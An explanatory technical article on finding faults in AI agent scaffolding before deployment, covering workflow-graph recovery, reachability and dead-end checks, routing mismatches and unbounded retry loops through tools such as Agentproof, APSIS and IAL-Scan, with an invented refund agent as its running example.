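# Finding failures in AI agents before deployment by analyzing their scaffolding

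## What an agent's scaffolding is, and what can be learned by reading it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using other programs such as databases, payment services and email. The agent's scaffolding is the ordinary code and configuration around the model. It includes the instructions the model receives, the order of the steps, the programs the agent may use, the credentials for those programs, the limits on repetition, and the points where a person has to give approval. Developers can search this code for faults before the agent runs, a practice called static analysis that computer scientists have long applied to other software. It is still an open question how much of the harm that agents cause could be prevented this way, because the search does not examine the model itself.

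### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model can write a request in a fixed format, for instance the name of an operation, `get_order`, together with an order number. The surrounding code extracts the request from the model's reply, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The code repeats these steps until a reply contains no request, then gives that reply to the user as the answer.

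A tool is an operation that the model may request in this way. The developer gives the model each tool's name, a brief description of its purpose and a list of its inputs. The model receives this information and the tool's results, but never the code behind the tool. One user message can lead to a chain of hundreds of requests, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding agent.

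The model determines what a request contains, and the scaffolding code determines nearly everything else, including which requests are possible, whose credentials each one runs under, what information the model receives when an operation fails, and whether anything stops the loop if it reaches round five hundred.

Researchers have not settled on a name for this code. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, use "agent scaffolding" for the software that passes messages between user, model and tools. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, includes the control loop, the tool definitions, and the handling of memory and the model's limited context. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) has the broadest definition, using "harness" for everything in the agent except the model.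 *Harness Engineering* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product that contains it. By that definition, the research agent mini-swe-agent has a scaffold of 100 lines of Python, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a harness that includes a permission system and plugins. The broad definition is more useful for finding faults, because a dangerous mistake can be in a credential or a missing approval as easily as in the control loop.

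### Steps, routers and shared state

Many developers split the task into steps and specify in advance which step may follow which, rather than leaving the order of work to one open loop. They usually do this with an orchestration framework, a library for combining models, tools and control logic into an agent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* that the motive is predictability. An agent that organizes its work purely through free-form prompts may go in circles, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition.

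The result is a workflow graph, with the steps as nodes and the permitted moves between them as edges. LangChain's *Graph API*, part of the documentation for the LangGraph framework, describes how these graphs work. Some edges always lead to the same next step, while others depend on a router, a step that chooses the next one, often from the model's output. The steps pass information through shared state, a set of named fields that they read and write. A new value in a field replaces the old one unless the developer has supplied a rule for combining them.

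A human checkpoint is a step where the agent stops until a person approves, refuses or answers. LangGraph saves the run's state at that point and, according to LangChain, waits indefinitely.

### A refund agent with six faults

Customer service is a typical use for agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of a decision that suits an agent, since it involves judgment and exceptions. The guide also sketches an order agent with one tool for tracking orders and another for starting refunds. The example used here is a somewhat fuller version for an online shop, with all of its details invented, including its faults.

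| Step | What happens | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the request | The model labels the message a refund request, an exchange request or a question. A router sends refunds to the lookup, questions to the email step, and exchanges to a step that drafts an exchange offer. | None |
| Look up the order | Two steps run in parallel. One reads the shop's order record, the other the courier's delivery record. Both write to the field `order_status`. | `get_order`, `get_delivery` |
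| Decide | The model chooses to refund, to refuse or to look again. A router sends the case to the payment step, the email step or back to the lookup. | None |
| Issue the refund | The code asks the payment provider to pay out the amount the model has set. | `issue_refund` |
| Email the customer | The model writes a message, the code sends it, and the run ends. | `send_email` |

The faults are these:

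- The exchange branch has no next step. Once the agent has drafted the offer, nothing sends it.
- The retry is unlimited. "Look again" leads back to the lookup as often as the model chooses it, and the shop's developer set no limit. (LangGraph would cut the run off by default, but only after 10,007 steps. It counts steps that run in parallel as one, so that leaves room for about 5,000 rounds of lookup and decision.)
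- Two parallel steps write one field, `order_status`, with no rule for combining what they write.
- No code handles a timeout at the payment provider.
- The email tool reaches too far. It accepts any recipient and can attach any customer's file, though the job only calls for a reply to the person who wrote in.
- A large refund needs no approval. $4,000 goes out by the same route as $4, although OpenAI's guide names "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that should bring in a person.

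Each of them leaves a behavioral gap, which is a situation the agent can encounter where its scaffolding provides no safe next step. These gaps would remain with a better model, though it might reach some of them less often, for example by never choosing "look again" more than twice.

### Reading the code, running it, watching it

Testing an agent on sample messages can miss such gaps, because each test covers only the path its run took. Suppose exchange requests make up one message in 200, and the developer replays 100 messages picked at random. The chance that none of them is an exchange request is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%, so the test will probably miss the dead end. A careful tester would write an exchange request on purpose, but only if they had thought of that branch. To test the payment timeout, they would also have to fake the provider's failure.

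Runtime monitoring means watching the agent while it works, and sometimes blocking an action before it goes through. A monitor can see the actual messages and amounts, so it can catch problems that reading the code can't reveal, such as an abusive email or a refund that the model had no good reason to grant. But it can report the endless retry only after the agent has retried often enough to look suspicious, and the dead end only after a customer is stuck in it.

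Static analysis doesn't require running the agent. An analyzer recovers the workflow graph from the code and follows every edge, including those no customer has ever triggered. In the refund agent, it would follow all three branches from the first router and find that one stops at a step that has no outgoing edge but isn't an end point. Several groups have built such tools for agents. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) adds one for finding loops and lists half a dozen related tools.

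*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) contrasts graph checking, which covers "all paths", with monitoring, which covers only "exercised paths". The researchers wrote 15 safety rules, such as that a human review must follow every drafted email. They then generated ten random runs for each of 18 workflows and checked the rules on both the runs and the graphs. For two common kinds of rule (a tool the agent must never use, and an action that some other action must follow), the graph check found every violation that appeared in the runs. It also found a drafted email with no review after it, on a path the random runs had missed. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one extra violation in workflows the researchers wrote themselves. The difference should be greater in bigger graphs, though, because these had at most a dozen nodes and ten random runs cover much of a graph that small.

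The analyzer cannot determine which of the permitted paths the model will choose, or whether it will choose well. For example, it can establish that the refund agent is able to pay out $4,000 without asking anyone, but not whether the model will approve a fraudulent claim.

### Right warnings and false alarms

Three figures measure how well an analyzer finds faults. Precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. Recall is the share of real faults that it finds. The false-positive rate is the share of fault-free programs that it flags.

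Chen and colleagues tested their analyzer, APSIS, on 135 workflows with a known bug and on the repaired version of each. The rates they report correspond to warnings on 113 of the buggy workflows and 11 of the repaired ones, which gives a recall of 113/135 (84%), a false-positive rate of 11/135 (8%), and a precision of 113/124 (91%).

Precision is the figure least likely to hold for other sets of workflows, because it depends on how common bugs are. Half the workflows in that test had a bug. If only one in ten did, the same analyzer would give about 84 right warnings and 73 wrong ones per thousand workflows, and its precision would drop to a little over half.

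A router's choice depends on the model's output, or on some other value that exists only when the agent runs, so a static analyzer treats every exit as possible. This assumption gives the analysis broad coverage but also causes some false alarms. APSIS makes the same assumption, and it assumes the worst when it cannot work out an edge at all. Suppose the shop repairs its sixth fault by having the router send refunds above $500 to a human checkpoint and smaller ones straight to payment. The graph still contains a path from the decision to the payment that skips the checkpoint, so an analyzer that looks only at the edges will report a missing approval, even though no large refund can take that path.

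Xavier and colleagues knowingly accept this drawback. If their rule check passes, no run through the graph can break the rule, but if it fails, the path it reports may never occur. They did not measure how often that happens. An analyzer could instead report only the paths it can prove possible. That would remove the false alarm about small refunds, but the analyzer would also miss real faults whose conditions it could not work out.

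### The central claim

The case for analyzing scaffolding comes down to a short argument.

Premise 1: The code around the model fixes some of an agent's harmful behavior in advance.

Premise 2: Somebody can read that code before deployment.

Conclusion: That part of the harm is preventable, whatever model the agent uses.

There is decent evidence that scaffolding shapes how agents fail. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses and found that each had its own pattern of failure, regardless of the model it ran. Goose tended to stop and report that it was stuck. OpenHands kept going until it accepted a plausible but wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that the same model could be over four times less safe under one harness than under another. Scaffolding also affects cost. When Alier Forment and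 colleagues gave one small model the same task under different scaffoldings, it finished under all of them, but the costs differed by a factor of 139.

Other results point the opposite way. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that a harness's effect depends strongly on the model. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), changing the model moved scores by 16.8 percentage points, while changing the harness moved them by only 4.9 to 7.2. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on long chains of coding requests under three alternative harnesses, and no harness raised any model's success rate.

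These last two findings weaken the first premise less than they seem to. They measure how often an agent completes its task, which unsurprisingly depends mostly on the model's ability. The premise requires only that, for certain faults, the code determines the outcome once the agent reaches the faulty step. In the refund agent, an exchange request gets stuck under any model that labels it correctly, though a worse model that mistook it for a question might at least email the customer. How often an agent reaches the faulty step can depend on the model, and for the unlimited retry it does so almost entirely. So "whatever model the agent uses" applies to the fault and its repair, but not to how much harm the repair prevents.

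The second premise holds for the developer but much less for anyone else. Rombaut had to leave Claude Code out of his study because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without published source, and he left out Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub's Copilot Workspace for similar reasons. Even a developer may not be able to read all of an agent's scaffolding. Some of Anthropic's tools run on the company's own servers, and Bolin points out that an external tool server can change the tools it offers during a conversation.

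The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that an analyzer can find these faults with few enough false alarms that developers read the warnings and repair the code. A fault that nobody notices is still harmful, even if anyone could have found it by reading the code. Even if all of this holds, "that part of the harm" could be most of the harm agents cause or a small fraction of it, and only the record of real incidents can show which.

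## How a workflow graph is recovered from code and checked for dead ends

The refund agent's exchange branch leads to a step with no way out, and on a drawing of the workflow anybody would spot it. But the developer never drew the workflow. In LangGraph they would have written something like this:

```python
g.add_node("classify", classify)
g.add_node("draft_offer", draft_offer)
g.add_node("send_email", send_email)
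g.add_edge("send_email", END)
g.add_conditional_edges("classify", route_request,
    ["get_order", "get_delivery", "draft_offer", "send_email"])
```

These are five ordinary Python function calls with strings among their arguments. A general-purpose static analyzer infers that control can pass from function A to function B if A contains a call to B. But `classify` doesn't call `draft_offer`. LangGraph calls it, after looking up a name that the router returned. The analyzer therefore finds the calls to `add_node` and `add_edge` but no route from one step to the next. The developer forgot to add an edge from `draft_offer` to `send_email`, but the code is still valid Python without that `add_edge` call.

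Chen and colleagues ran CodeQL, a widely used tool for querying source code, on their buggy workflows. It caught about one in fourteen, and the frameworks' own validators caught none. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFlow* that analyzers can miss more than edges. In OpenAI's agent library, a developer lets one agent pass work to another by listing the second in the first's `handoffs` argument. An analyzer without information about the library finds only a list inside a constructor call.

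### Rebuilding the graph

Agentproof copies the graph from the workflow object that the framework has already built. This requires running the developer's code that constructs the workflow, but not running the agent or calling a model. The copying works differently for each of the four frameworks that Xavier and colleagues cover.

LangGraph is the easy case because its compiled object already stores steps as nodes and the moves between them as edges, with special markers for start and end. The extractor copies the nodes and edges, uses the markers as entry and exit, and labels an edge conditional where LangGraph does. Then it assigns each step a kind based on its attached tools and its name. The name is a weak clue because a step counts as a human checkpoint only if its name contains "human", so one called `manager_signoff` becomes an ordinary model step.

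AutoGen organizes agents as a group chat, so the nodes are speakers and an edge means that one agent may speak after another. The extractor reads either a team with a fixed speaking order or a list of agents with the permitted transitions. AutoGen has no start and end markers, so the extractor adds them and connects every speaker without a successor to the end marker. This makes the dead-end check almost useless for AutoGen, because if a developer forgets to give a speaker a successor, the extractor treats that speaker as a normal end of the chat.

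In CrewAI, a developer writes a list of tasks and chooses a mode. The extractor creates a node for each task. In sequential mode it draws an edge from each task to the next, and in hierarchical mode it draws edges from a manager to the tasks. It also adds edges where the developer has specified that a task needs another task's output.

Google ADK nests agents inside one another, for example a sequence containing a parallel group of two agents. The extractor walks down this tree and flattens it, turning sequences into chains, parallel groups into forks, and loop agents into chains with an edge back to the start.

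The extractors recovered every node and edge in 27 test cases, but the researchers wrote those cases themselves, using simplified stand-ins for the real framework objects. It is unknown how well the method works on messy code written by other people.

Reading the finished object also shows only one version of it. If the construction code adds a step only when some setting is on, an analyzer that builds the workflow with the setting off misses that step. AgentFlow reads the source text instead, using a catalogue of what 143 functions and other constructs mean in five frameworks. When it finds the variable `send_email` in an agent's tool list, it traces the variable to its definition and records that the agent can send email. On 60 real projects, AgentFlow recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges. Agentic Radar, which only parses syntax, recovered 2.5 nodes and 2 edges, and Agent-Wiz, another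 parser, recovered 4 nodes and no edges. The comparison slightly favors AgentFlow because it also counts prompts and memory as nodes. But a tool that recovers no edges can't help find dead ends, because no step appears to lead to another.

### Six checks on the graph

Xavier and colleagues define an agent workflow graph as

G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v₀, V_f).

The workflow graph has a set of steps, V, and a set of permitted moves between them, E ⊆ V × V. It has one entry, v₀, and a set of exits, V_f. The function κ_V labels each step as one of eight kinds (entry, exit, tool, model call, router, human, subgraph or pass-through), and κ_E labels each edge as one of four (direct, conditional, parallel or loop). T lists the tools that each tool step declares.

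The check relies mainly on two more sets. Reach(v₀) contains every step reachable from the entry, and RevReach(V_f) contains every step that can reach an exit.

| Check | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Exit reachability | V_f ⊆ Reach(v₀) | Some path leads from the entry to each exit. |
| Reverse reachability | Reach(v₀) ⊆ RevReach(V_f) | Wherever a run can get to, some path leads on to an exit. |
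| No dead ends | ∀v ∈ V: κ_V(v) ≠ EXIT ⇒ ∃u: (v, u) ∈ E | Every step other than an exit has a next step. |
| Router shape | ∀(v, u) ∈ E: κ_V(v) = ROUTER ⇒ κ_E(v, u) = CONDITIONAL | Every edge out of a router is conditional. |
| Human presence | ∃v ∈ V: κ_V(v) = HUMAN | The graph contains a human checkpoint somewhere. |
| Tool declaration | ∀v ∈ V: κ_V(v) = TOOL ⇒ T(v) ≠ ∅ | Every tool step names its tools. |

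The second and third checks overlap. A step from which a run can get to an exit must have a next step, unless it is an exit itself, so any reachable step that passes the second check also passes the third. The third check, for dead ends, can therefore find new problems only in steps that no run can reach.

None of the six requires that a run can reach every step. The paper's overview lists unreachable nodes among the defects that Agentproof detects, but the formal definitions require only that exits be reachable. Suppose the shop adds a fraud check to the refund agent and connects it to the payment step, but forgets to add an edge leading into the fraud check. Every refund then skips the fraud check. All the checks on reachability and dead ends still pass, because the new step has a successor and the exit is still reachable.

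*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verifies three structural properties: that runs can reach the steps, that the edges are valid, and that no step reads a variable that nothing has written. The last check passes if any reachable earlier step writes the variable. It would catch an email step that reads a `refund_id` no step sets, but not the more likely mistake, where the payment step sets `refund_id` and customers with a question reach the email step without passing through payment.

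### The exchange branch, worked by hand

The refund agent has nine nodes if each router counts as part of the step before it: `start`, `classify`, `get_order`, `get_delivery`, `decide`, `issue_refund`, `send_email`, `draft_offer` and `end`. Agentproof would search this graph in both directions. The forward search starts at the entry and follows the edges, adding the new nodes it reaches in each round. The backward search starts at the exit and follows the edges in reverse.

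| Round | Forward search adds | Backward search adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `start` | `end` |
| 1 | `classify` | `send_email` |
| 2 | `get_order`, `get_delivery`, `draft_offer`, `send_email` | `classify`, `decide`, `issue_refund` |
| 3 | `decide`, `end` | `start`, `get_order`, `get_delivery` |
| 4 | `issue_refund` | nothing |

The forward search finds all nine nodes, and the backward search finds all of them except `draft_offer`. A run can enter that step but can never finish from it. Agentproof then shows the developer a shortest path to the fault, called a witness: `start` → `classify` → `draft_offer` (stuck). Adding an edge from `draft_offer` to `send_email` lets the backward search find `draft_offer`, and the warning disappears.

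In this example the simple dead-end check would have been enough, since `draft_offer` has no outgoing edge. The backward search proves its worth when the stuck part is bigger. If `draft_offer` led to a step that checks the stock, and that step led only back to `draft_offer`, both would have a successor and the dead-end check would pass. The backward search would still reach neither of them. (The agent's other loop, from `decide` back to the lookup, passes both checks, because `decide` can also lead to the exit. Whether a run ever takes that way out is a different problem.)

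Chen and colleagues found a dead end of this kind in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, where a final step had no edge to the end of the workflow, and the maintainers fixed it. But some developers deliberately use a step without a successor to halt after an error, so Agentproof lets them switch off the warning for a particular step.

### What APSIS adds

These checks use little beyond the shape of the graph. Chen and colleagues reviewed 783 reports of workflow bugs and classified only about a quarter as structural defects, which are visible in the nodes and edges, and the rest as step-level defects. The true share of structural defects may be higher, since developers who notice a missing edge usually add it without filing a report. Still, a tool that checks only the graph's shape will miss many bugs.

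APSIS therefore stores more about each workflow. It defines a workflow as W = (V, E, Σ, κ, λ), where V, E and κ are again steps, edges and kinds of step. Σ contains the fields of shared state, each with its rule for merging simultaneous writes. λ labels steps and edges to show which inputs a step requires, which inputs have a default value, where a router may send a run, and what role an agent has, such as coordinator.

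The label for required inputs can reveal a dead end that the arrows don't show. In some frameworks, a step starts only when all its required inputs have arrived. If the refund agent ran on such a framework and no other step was connected to supply the `amount` that the payment step required, the payment would never start, even though the drawing would show an arrow into the payment step and an arrow out of it.

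APSIS turns the workflow into a list of facts, such as "there is an edge from `classify` to `draft_offer`", and looks for faults with rules called Horn clauses. A Horn clause has one conclusion on the left and a list of conditions on the right, and the conclusion holds whenever all the conditions do. Two of them are enough to define what it means for step u to lead to step v, directly or indirectly:

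reaches(u, v) ⇐ succ(u, v)

reaches(u, v) ⇐ succ(u, w), reaches(w, v)

The first covers the case where v comes immediately after u. The second covers longer routes, by way of some step w in between. The rule for dead-end branches, slightly simplified, is

fire(t) ⇐ branch(r, t), ¬settles(t), branch(r, t′), settles(t′)

This rule produces a warning about step t if a router r can send a run to t, no path from t leads to a proper ending, and another branch from r, t′, does lead to one. In the refund agent, r is `classify`, t is `draft_offer` and t′ could be `send_email`. The catalogue has twelve detectors, each made of one or more such rules. To cover a new kind of fault, someone writes a new rule without changing the rest of the program.

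APSIS counts a human checkpoint as a proper ending, because a run may legitimately pause there, but Agentproof does not. Suppose the shop's workflow sends exchange requests to an employee and has no edge leading out of that step. Agentproof reports a dead end, while APSIS's dead-end rule does not apply. The workflow is fine if the shop intended the employee to take over the case, but if the agent was supposed to act on the employee's answer, the customer is stuck.

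APSIS also considers the engine that runs the workflow, because the same graph can be faulty on one engine and harmless on another. Chen and colleagues distinguish four kinds of engine. The first starts each step when its inputs arrive. The second, which LangGraph uses, works in rounds and finishes every step in a round before starting the next. The third passes messages between agents in a group chat, and the fourth runs workflows exported from visual editors. If one step passes a number to another that expects text, the fourth kind converts the number automatically, while the first requires the data types to match. Each rule can therefore specify which engines it applies to.

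### Routes to steps that don't exist

In LangGraph, a router can choose the next step by returning its name. Chen and colleagues cite a bug report about a research agent whose router returned `researcher_tool_node`, although the developer had registered the step as `researcher_tools`. A code editor wouldn't flag this mismatch as it would a misspelled function, because the name is a string and any string is valid Python. APSIS collects the names that each router may return and warns about any that match no step in the program.

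A bug in LangChain shows a subtler version. The library's ready-made function for building an agent is `create_agent`, and LangChain's *create agent* reference page describes the result as the usual loop between a model step and a tools step. After the model step, a router chooses the next step, and a path map lists the destinations the developer allows it to choose. In the default configuration, the path map contained the tools step and the exit, but the router's code could also return the model step. It did so when all the requested tool results were already there, for example because add-on code had supplied a saved result instead of running the tool again. The run then crashed because the path map had no entry for the model step.

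Every step in this example exists, and a search for dead ends in a graph drawn from the path map would find nothing. APSIS found the bug by comparing the path map with the destinations that the router declares. LangChain's maintainers have since added the missing route. Chen and colleagues list 36 previously unknown bugs that APSIS found in public projects. Six are routing faults, and three of those are this same mismatch between a router and its path map.

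### Sub-workflows with missing inputs

Developers also put workflows inside a single step of another workflow. The inner workflow declares the inputs it needs, and the outer one has to connect something to each. In a case from Microsoft's Agent Framework, the developer connected the inner workflow's output but not the input for receiving answers to its requests, so the inner steps waited for data that never came. This kind of fault isn't visible in either graph alone, so APSIS analyzes the two together.

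The rule for this, as Chen and colleagues write it, applies only when the inner workflow serves as a tool, requires an input, and has no input connected at all. If the refund agent's lookup were an inner workflow that needed an order number and a country, and the developer connected only the order number, there would be no warning. None of the 36 new bugs is of this type, so there is little evidence of how often it happens outside the bug reports.

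### An older idea from business processes

Companies were drawing their procedures as graphs long before language-model agents existed. An insurer's claims process, for example, has steps, branches and approvals, as an agent's workflow does. In the 1990s, researchers, most prominently Wil van der Aalst, worked out how to check such processes for errors. They modeled a process as a Petri net, a kind of diagram in which tokens move from place to place as work gets done. A process is sound if every case can be completed, no work is left over when it completes, and there are no dead tasks, which are tasks that no case can reach.

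Agentproof's backward search essentially checks the first of these conditions. None of its six checks covers the third, which would have caught the unreachable fraud check. The omission is odd, because the third condition is part of the standard definition and checking it needs no new computation. The forward search already produces the set of reachable steps.

The older methods must be adapted for agents. Chen and colleagues observe that the designer of a business process usually fixes the possible next tasks and the conditions for leaving a loop. In an agent, the model may supply the name of the next step at runtime, and that name may not match any existing step. The older tools also start from a deliberately drawn diagram, which agent developers don't have.

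### Routes and graphs that change at run time

In some routers, the model writes the name of the next step, and the code passes it straight to the framework. No analyzer can list the possible destinations, because the code doesn't contain them.

Assuming that such a router can lead anywhere is cautious for some checks but not for dead ends. When an analyzer checks whether a run can reach the payment step without approval, the extra edges can only cause extra warnings. But they can hide a dead end, because "anywhere" includes the exit, so a step that can never finish appears to have a way out. The analyzer therefore has to choose how to treat these edges based on what it is checking. APSIS assumes the worst about them and gives a warning here. If a program has many routers of this type, its developer will get many warnings that mean only that the analysis was inconclusive.

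Other agents change the graph while they run, for instance by adding a new agent to a team. The graph that was checked before deployment is then no longer the one running. Xavier and colleagues concede this and suggest checking again after each change. That seems practical, as their structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes a stricter rule under which a running plan cannot be modified and every change creates a new version. Each version could then be checked before it starts. Wei has not built the system, though, and these checks would happen during the run, so they would not find faults before deployment.

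### Agents that are a single loop

The simplest graph that `create_agent` builds has four nodes: entry, model, tools and exit. The entry leads to the model, the model leads to the tools or the exit, and the tools lead back to the model. Both searches find all four nodes, so there are no dead ends or unreachable steps. Every agent of this design passes these checks, regardless of how harmful its tools could be.

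Suppose the shop rebuilt the refund agent this way, with four tools and a prompt describing the procedure. The graph would lose the dead end, but it would also lose the rule that a refund comes after a lookup. It would allow any tool in any order, so there would be 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of ten tool calls, and an analyzer couldn't tell from the edges which ones are sensible. The procedure would be in the prompt, where a graph search can't follow it. An analyzer of such an agent has to examine its tools, credentials, limits and approvals instead.

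The `create_agent` bug shows that even this small loop can contain a routing fault. The fault was in LangChain's code, so one repair fixed it for everyone who updates. Developers who use the function define very little of the graph themselves, so they have few chances to introduce such faults.

### How many agents are like this

Nearly all coding agents are built around such a loop. *Harness Engineering* found variations of it in all eleven systems it studied. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compared OpenAI's Codex CLI with OpenCode and a small research agent called Ark, and found that the core of each was one `while` loop in which the model picks the next tool. Many coding agents have somewhat more structure. In Rombaut's sample, 11 of 13 combined several types of loop, such as one that writes code, tests it and repairs it. Developers have also begun to build outer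 loops that start an agent, verify its work and run it again, a practice that became known as "loop engineering" in June 2026. An outer loop has steps and stopping rules, so it may contain more to check than the agent itself.

Studies of agents in general conflict on how common predefined workflows are. Wei surveyed 70 open-source projects and classified 42, or 60%, as plain agent loops. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in use or in pilot projects. Sixteen of those agents followed a workflow that the developers had laid out in advance, and only one explored freely.

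Part of the gap comes from which agents each study counted. Open-source projects include many experiments and general-purpose assistants, while a company that deploys an agent to customers has reasons to restrict what it does. An agent can also be restricted in some ways and open-ended in others. In one of Pan and colleagues' cases, an agent for insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but decides for itself how to do each task. A graph check would cover the fixed sequence but not what happens within each task.

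Seventeen of the 20 teams had written their own code rather than use a framework. Agentproof and APSIS both rely on knowing the framework, so they could have read at most three of the 20 agents as they stood. Pan and colleagues also ran a survey, in which 61% of deployed agents used a framework, with LangChain and LangGraph the most common at 25%. Neither sample is random, and both date from 2025. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an industry shift from open-ended chat loops toward explicit workflow graphs, but gives no figures. If the shift is real, the tools will be able to read more agents.

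Agents built in visual editors such as n8n don't need their graph recovered, because users connect the steps on a screen and the editor saves a file that lists every node and connection. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, collected 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a language model. These average about 17 working steps, enough for a dead end to go unnoticed. The researchers discarded connections that they could not match to a step, so the dataset may be missing some of the routing faults that APSIS looks for. The workflows are also shared templates, and nobody knows how many of them are in use.

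The graph checks suit workflows built in a supported framework or a visual editor, but there is little for them to check in most coding agents. A large group of business agents falls in between. These agents follow a real sequence of steps in custom code, and the checks could help if someone put in the effort to supply the graph. Xavier and colleagues estimate that describing an eight-step email workflow by hand for SPIN, a general-purpose verification tool, takes about 60 lines, and a developer would have to update them every time the workflow changed.

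## Loops that nothing is certain to stop

Most coding agents contain a single loop that ends when the model answers without requesting a tool. The loop passes the graph checks because this exit always exists, but nothing guarantees that the model will ever take it. The refund agent has the same problem, since the model can choose "look again" after every lookup.

A loop is a fault only when it lacks an effective bound, meaning a fixed limit on turns, time or cost that covers the whole repeated path and doesn't depend on the model's output. An analyzer that warned about every loop would be useless, because agents need loops. A coding agent, for example, has to run the tests, read the failures and edit the code again.

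### An exit is not a bound

Some loops have no exit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a help page for an error message, gives a simple example in which step `a` leads to step `b` and `b` leads only back to `a`. Agentproof's backward search catches this kind of loop, and APSIS has a rule for it.

Other loops have an exit, but the model's output, a tool's result or an error determines whether the run takes it. The refund agent's retry is one of these. It passes the backward search, which requires only that some path leads from `decide` to the end. A run is certain to finish only if every path leads there, and one path repeats the lookup forever. Checking the graph for this stricter condition wouldn't help, because every loop would fail it, even if the developer had limited its rounds.

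The model may never take the exit, because its choices in successive rounds are not independent. When the courier has no record of a parcel, every lookup returns the same blank, and a model that chose "look again" after the first blank will probably do so after the second. If the choices were independent and the model chose "look again" half the time, the chance of more than ten rounds would be 1 in 1,024.

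A counter solves this. The shop could add a field called `lookups` to the shared state, have the `decide` step increase it by one on each visit, and write the router like this:

```python
def route_decision(state):
    if state["choice"] == "refund":
        return "issue_refund"
    if state["choice"] == "look_again" and state["lookups"] < 3:
        return ["get_order", "get_delivery"]
    return "send_email"
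```

The number of lookups left now falls in every round, and the loop can't continue when none are left, so the run must leave the loop after at most three decisions, whatever the model chooses. Computer scientists use much the same argument to prove that ordinary programs terminate. They find a quantity that shrinks each time around the loop and can't shrink forever. The repair doesn't change the arrows in the workflow graph, so an analyzer has to read the router's code to detect it.

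A limit can also be present in the code and still fail to stop the loop. Microsoft's *Termination*, a page of the AutoGen documentation, describes a chat between a writing agent and a critic agent, and notes that without a stopping condition "a run can go on forever". In the example, one condition is met when the chat reaches ten messages, and the other when the critic writes "APPROVE". If the developer joins them with `|` ("or"), the chat ends after ten messages at the latest. With `&` ("and"), the chat can't end until the critic approves, which might never happen. An analyzer that only looked for a number near the loop would accept both versions.

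### How IAL-Scan works

*When Agents Do Not Stop* introduced IAL-Scan in July 2026, an analyzer that searches Python agents for loops without an effective bound. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop". The analyzer works on agents built with any of eight frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenAI's agent library.

The researchers explain it with a loop from bisheng, an open-source project. The code calls a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and repeats the call as long as the model's reply ends with a tool request. If the model requests a web search, the code adds two messages to the conversation before the next call, so each call is longer than the last. If the model requests any other tool, a `break` statement ends the inner loop over the requested tools but not the outer loop that calls the model, so the model receives the same messages again. The code has no timeout and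 no limit on the number of calls.

IAL-Scan starts by parsing the code and recording six kinds of facts: units of code such as functions, controllers that determine whether something repeats, calls to models and tools, changes to stored data, limits, and exits. In bisheng it records one function, one loop whose condition depends on the model's output, one costly model call, one change that makes the conversation longer, and one exit, but no limit. Like AgentFlow, IAL-Scan relies on a description of what each framework's functions do. When it can't determine a call's target, it marks the target as unresolved.

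It then builds a dependence graph from these facts. The nodes are functions, controllers, costly calls and growing data, and the edges show how one can lead to another. The edges include routes that no developer drew, such as an error handler that repeats a failed call or a tool that starts the same agent again. Unlike a workflow graph, this graph also contains loops inside a step.

IAL-Scan next finds the strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where every node can reach every other. In the refund agent, `get_order`, `get_delivery` and `decide` form such a group. `classify` is not part of it, because no path leads back there. The search ignores exits and limits because it only needs to establish what can repeat. IAL-Scan then discards groups that no run can reach and groups without any agent activity, costly call or growing data. It also discards familiar harmless loops,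 such as code that reads a long list page by page.

For each remaining group, IAL-Scan selects the controller, the code that determines whether the loop repeats. It classifies the controller as deterministic or as dependent on the model, a tool, an outside system, an error or a mixture of these. The refund agent's controller is the router after `decide` and bisheng's is the condition of the `while` loop, and both depend on the model.

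The last static test checks whether a limit covers the loop. A limit counts only if it constrains the controller or the whole scope in which the loop runs. IAL-Scan accepts limits it can verify in the code, limits set in the configuration, and framework defaults. It rejects limits that are weak, switched off, ineffective or easy to bypass, and reports the loop if no acceptable limit remains.

Finally, a language model, GPT-5.5, reviews each candidate along with the relevant code. It can recommend discarding a candidate, for example because the code is only a test or contains a limit that the static analysis missed. IAL-Scan follows the recommendation only if the code supports it and the recommendation doesn't contradict the recorded facts. The language model can't add new findings.

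### Retries after a bad reply

Two more of the study's cases are retry loops, which developers write to make an agent more reliable. In the LiteRAG project, a planner asks the model for a plan and tries to parse it. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and asks again. It also asks again if the plan parses but the program rejects it. Neither retry has a limit, so a model that keeps using a format the parser can't read will keep the planner running.

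The other case is in NVIDIA's blueprint for a virtual assistant. The code calls the model inside a `while True` loop and leaves the loop when the reply contains text or a tool request. If the reply is empty, the code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again. A working model will nearly always end the loop on the first call, so this loop is much less likely to run indefinitely than LiteRAG's. But a fault that made every reply empty would keep the loop running, and each call would send a longer conversation and cost more than the one before.

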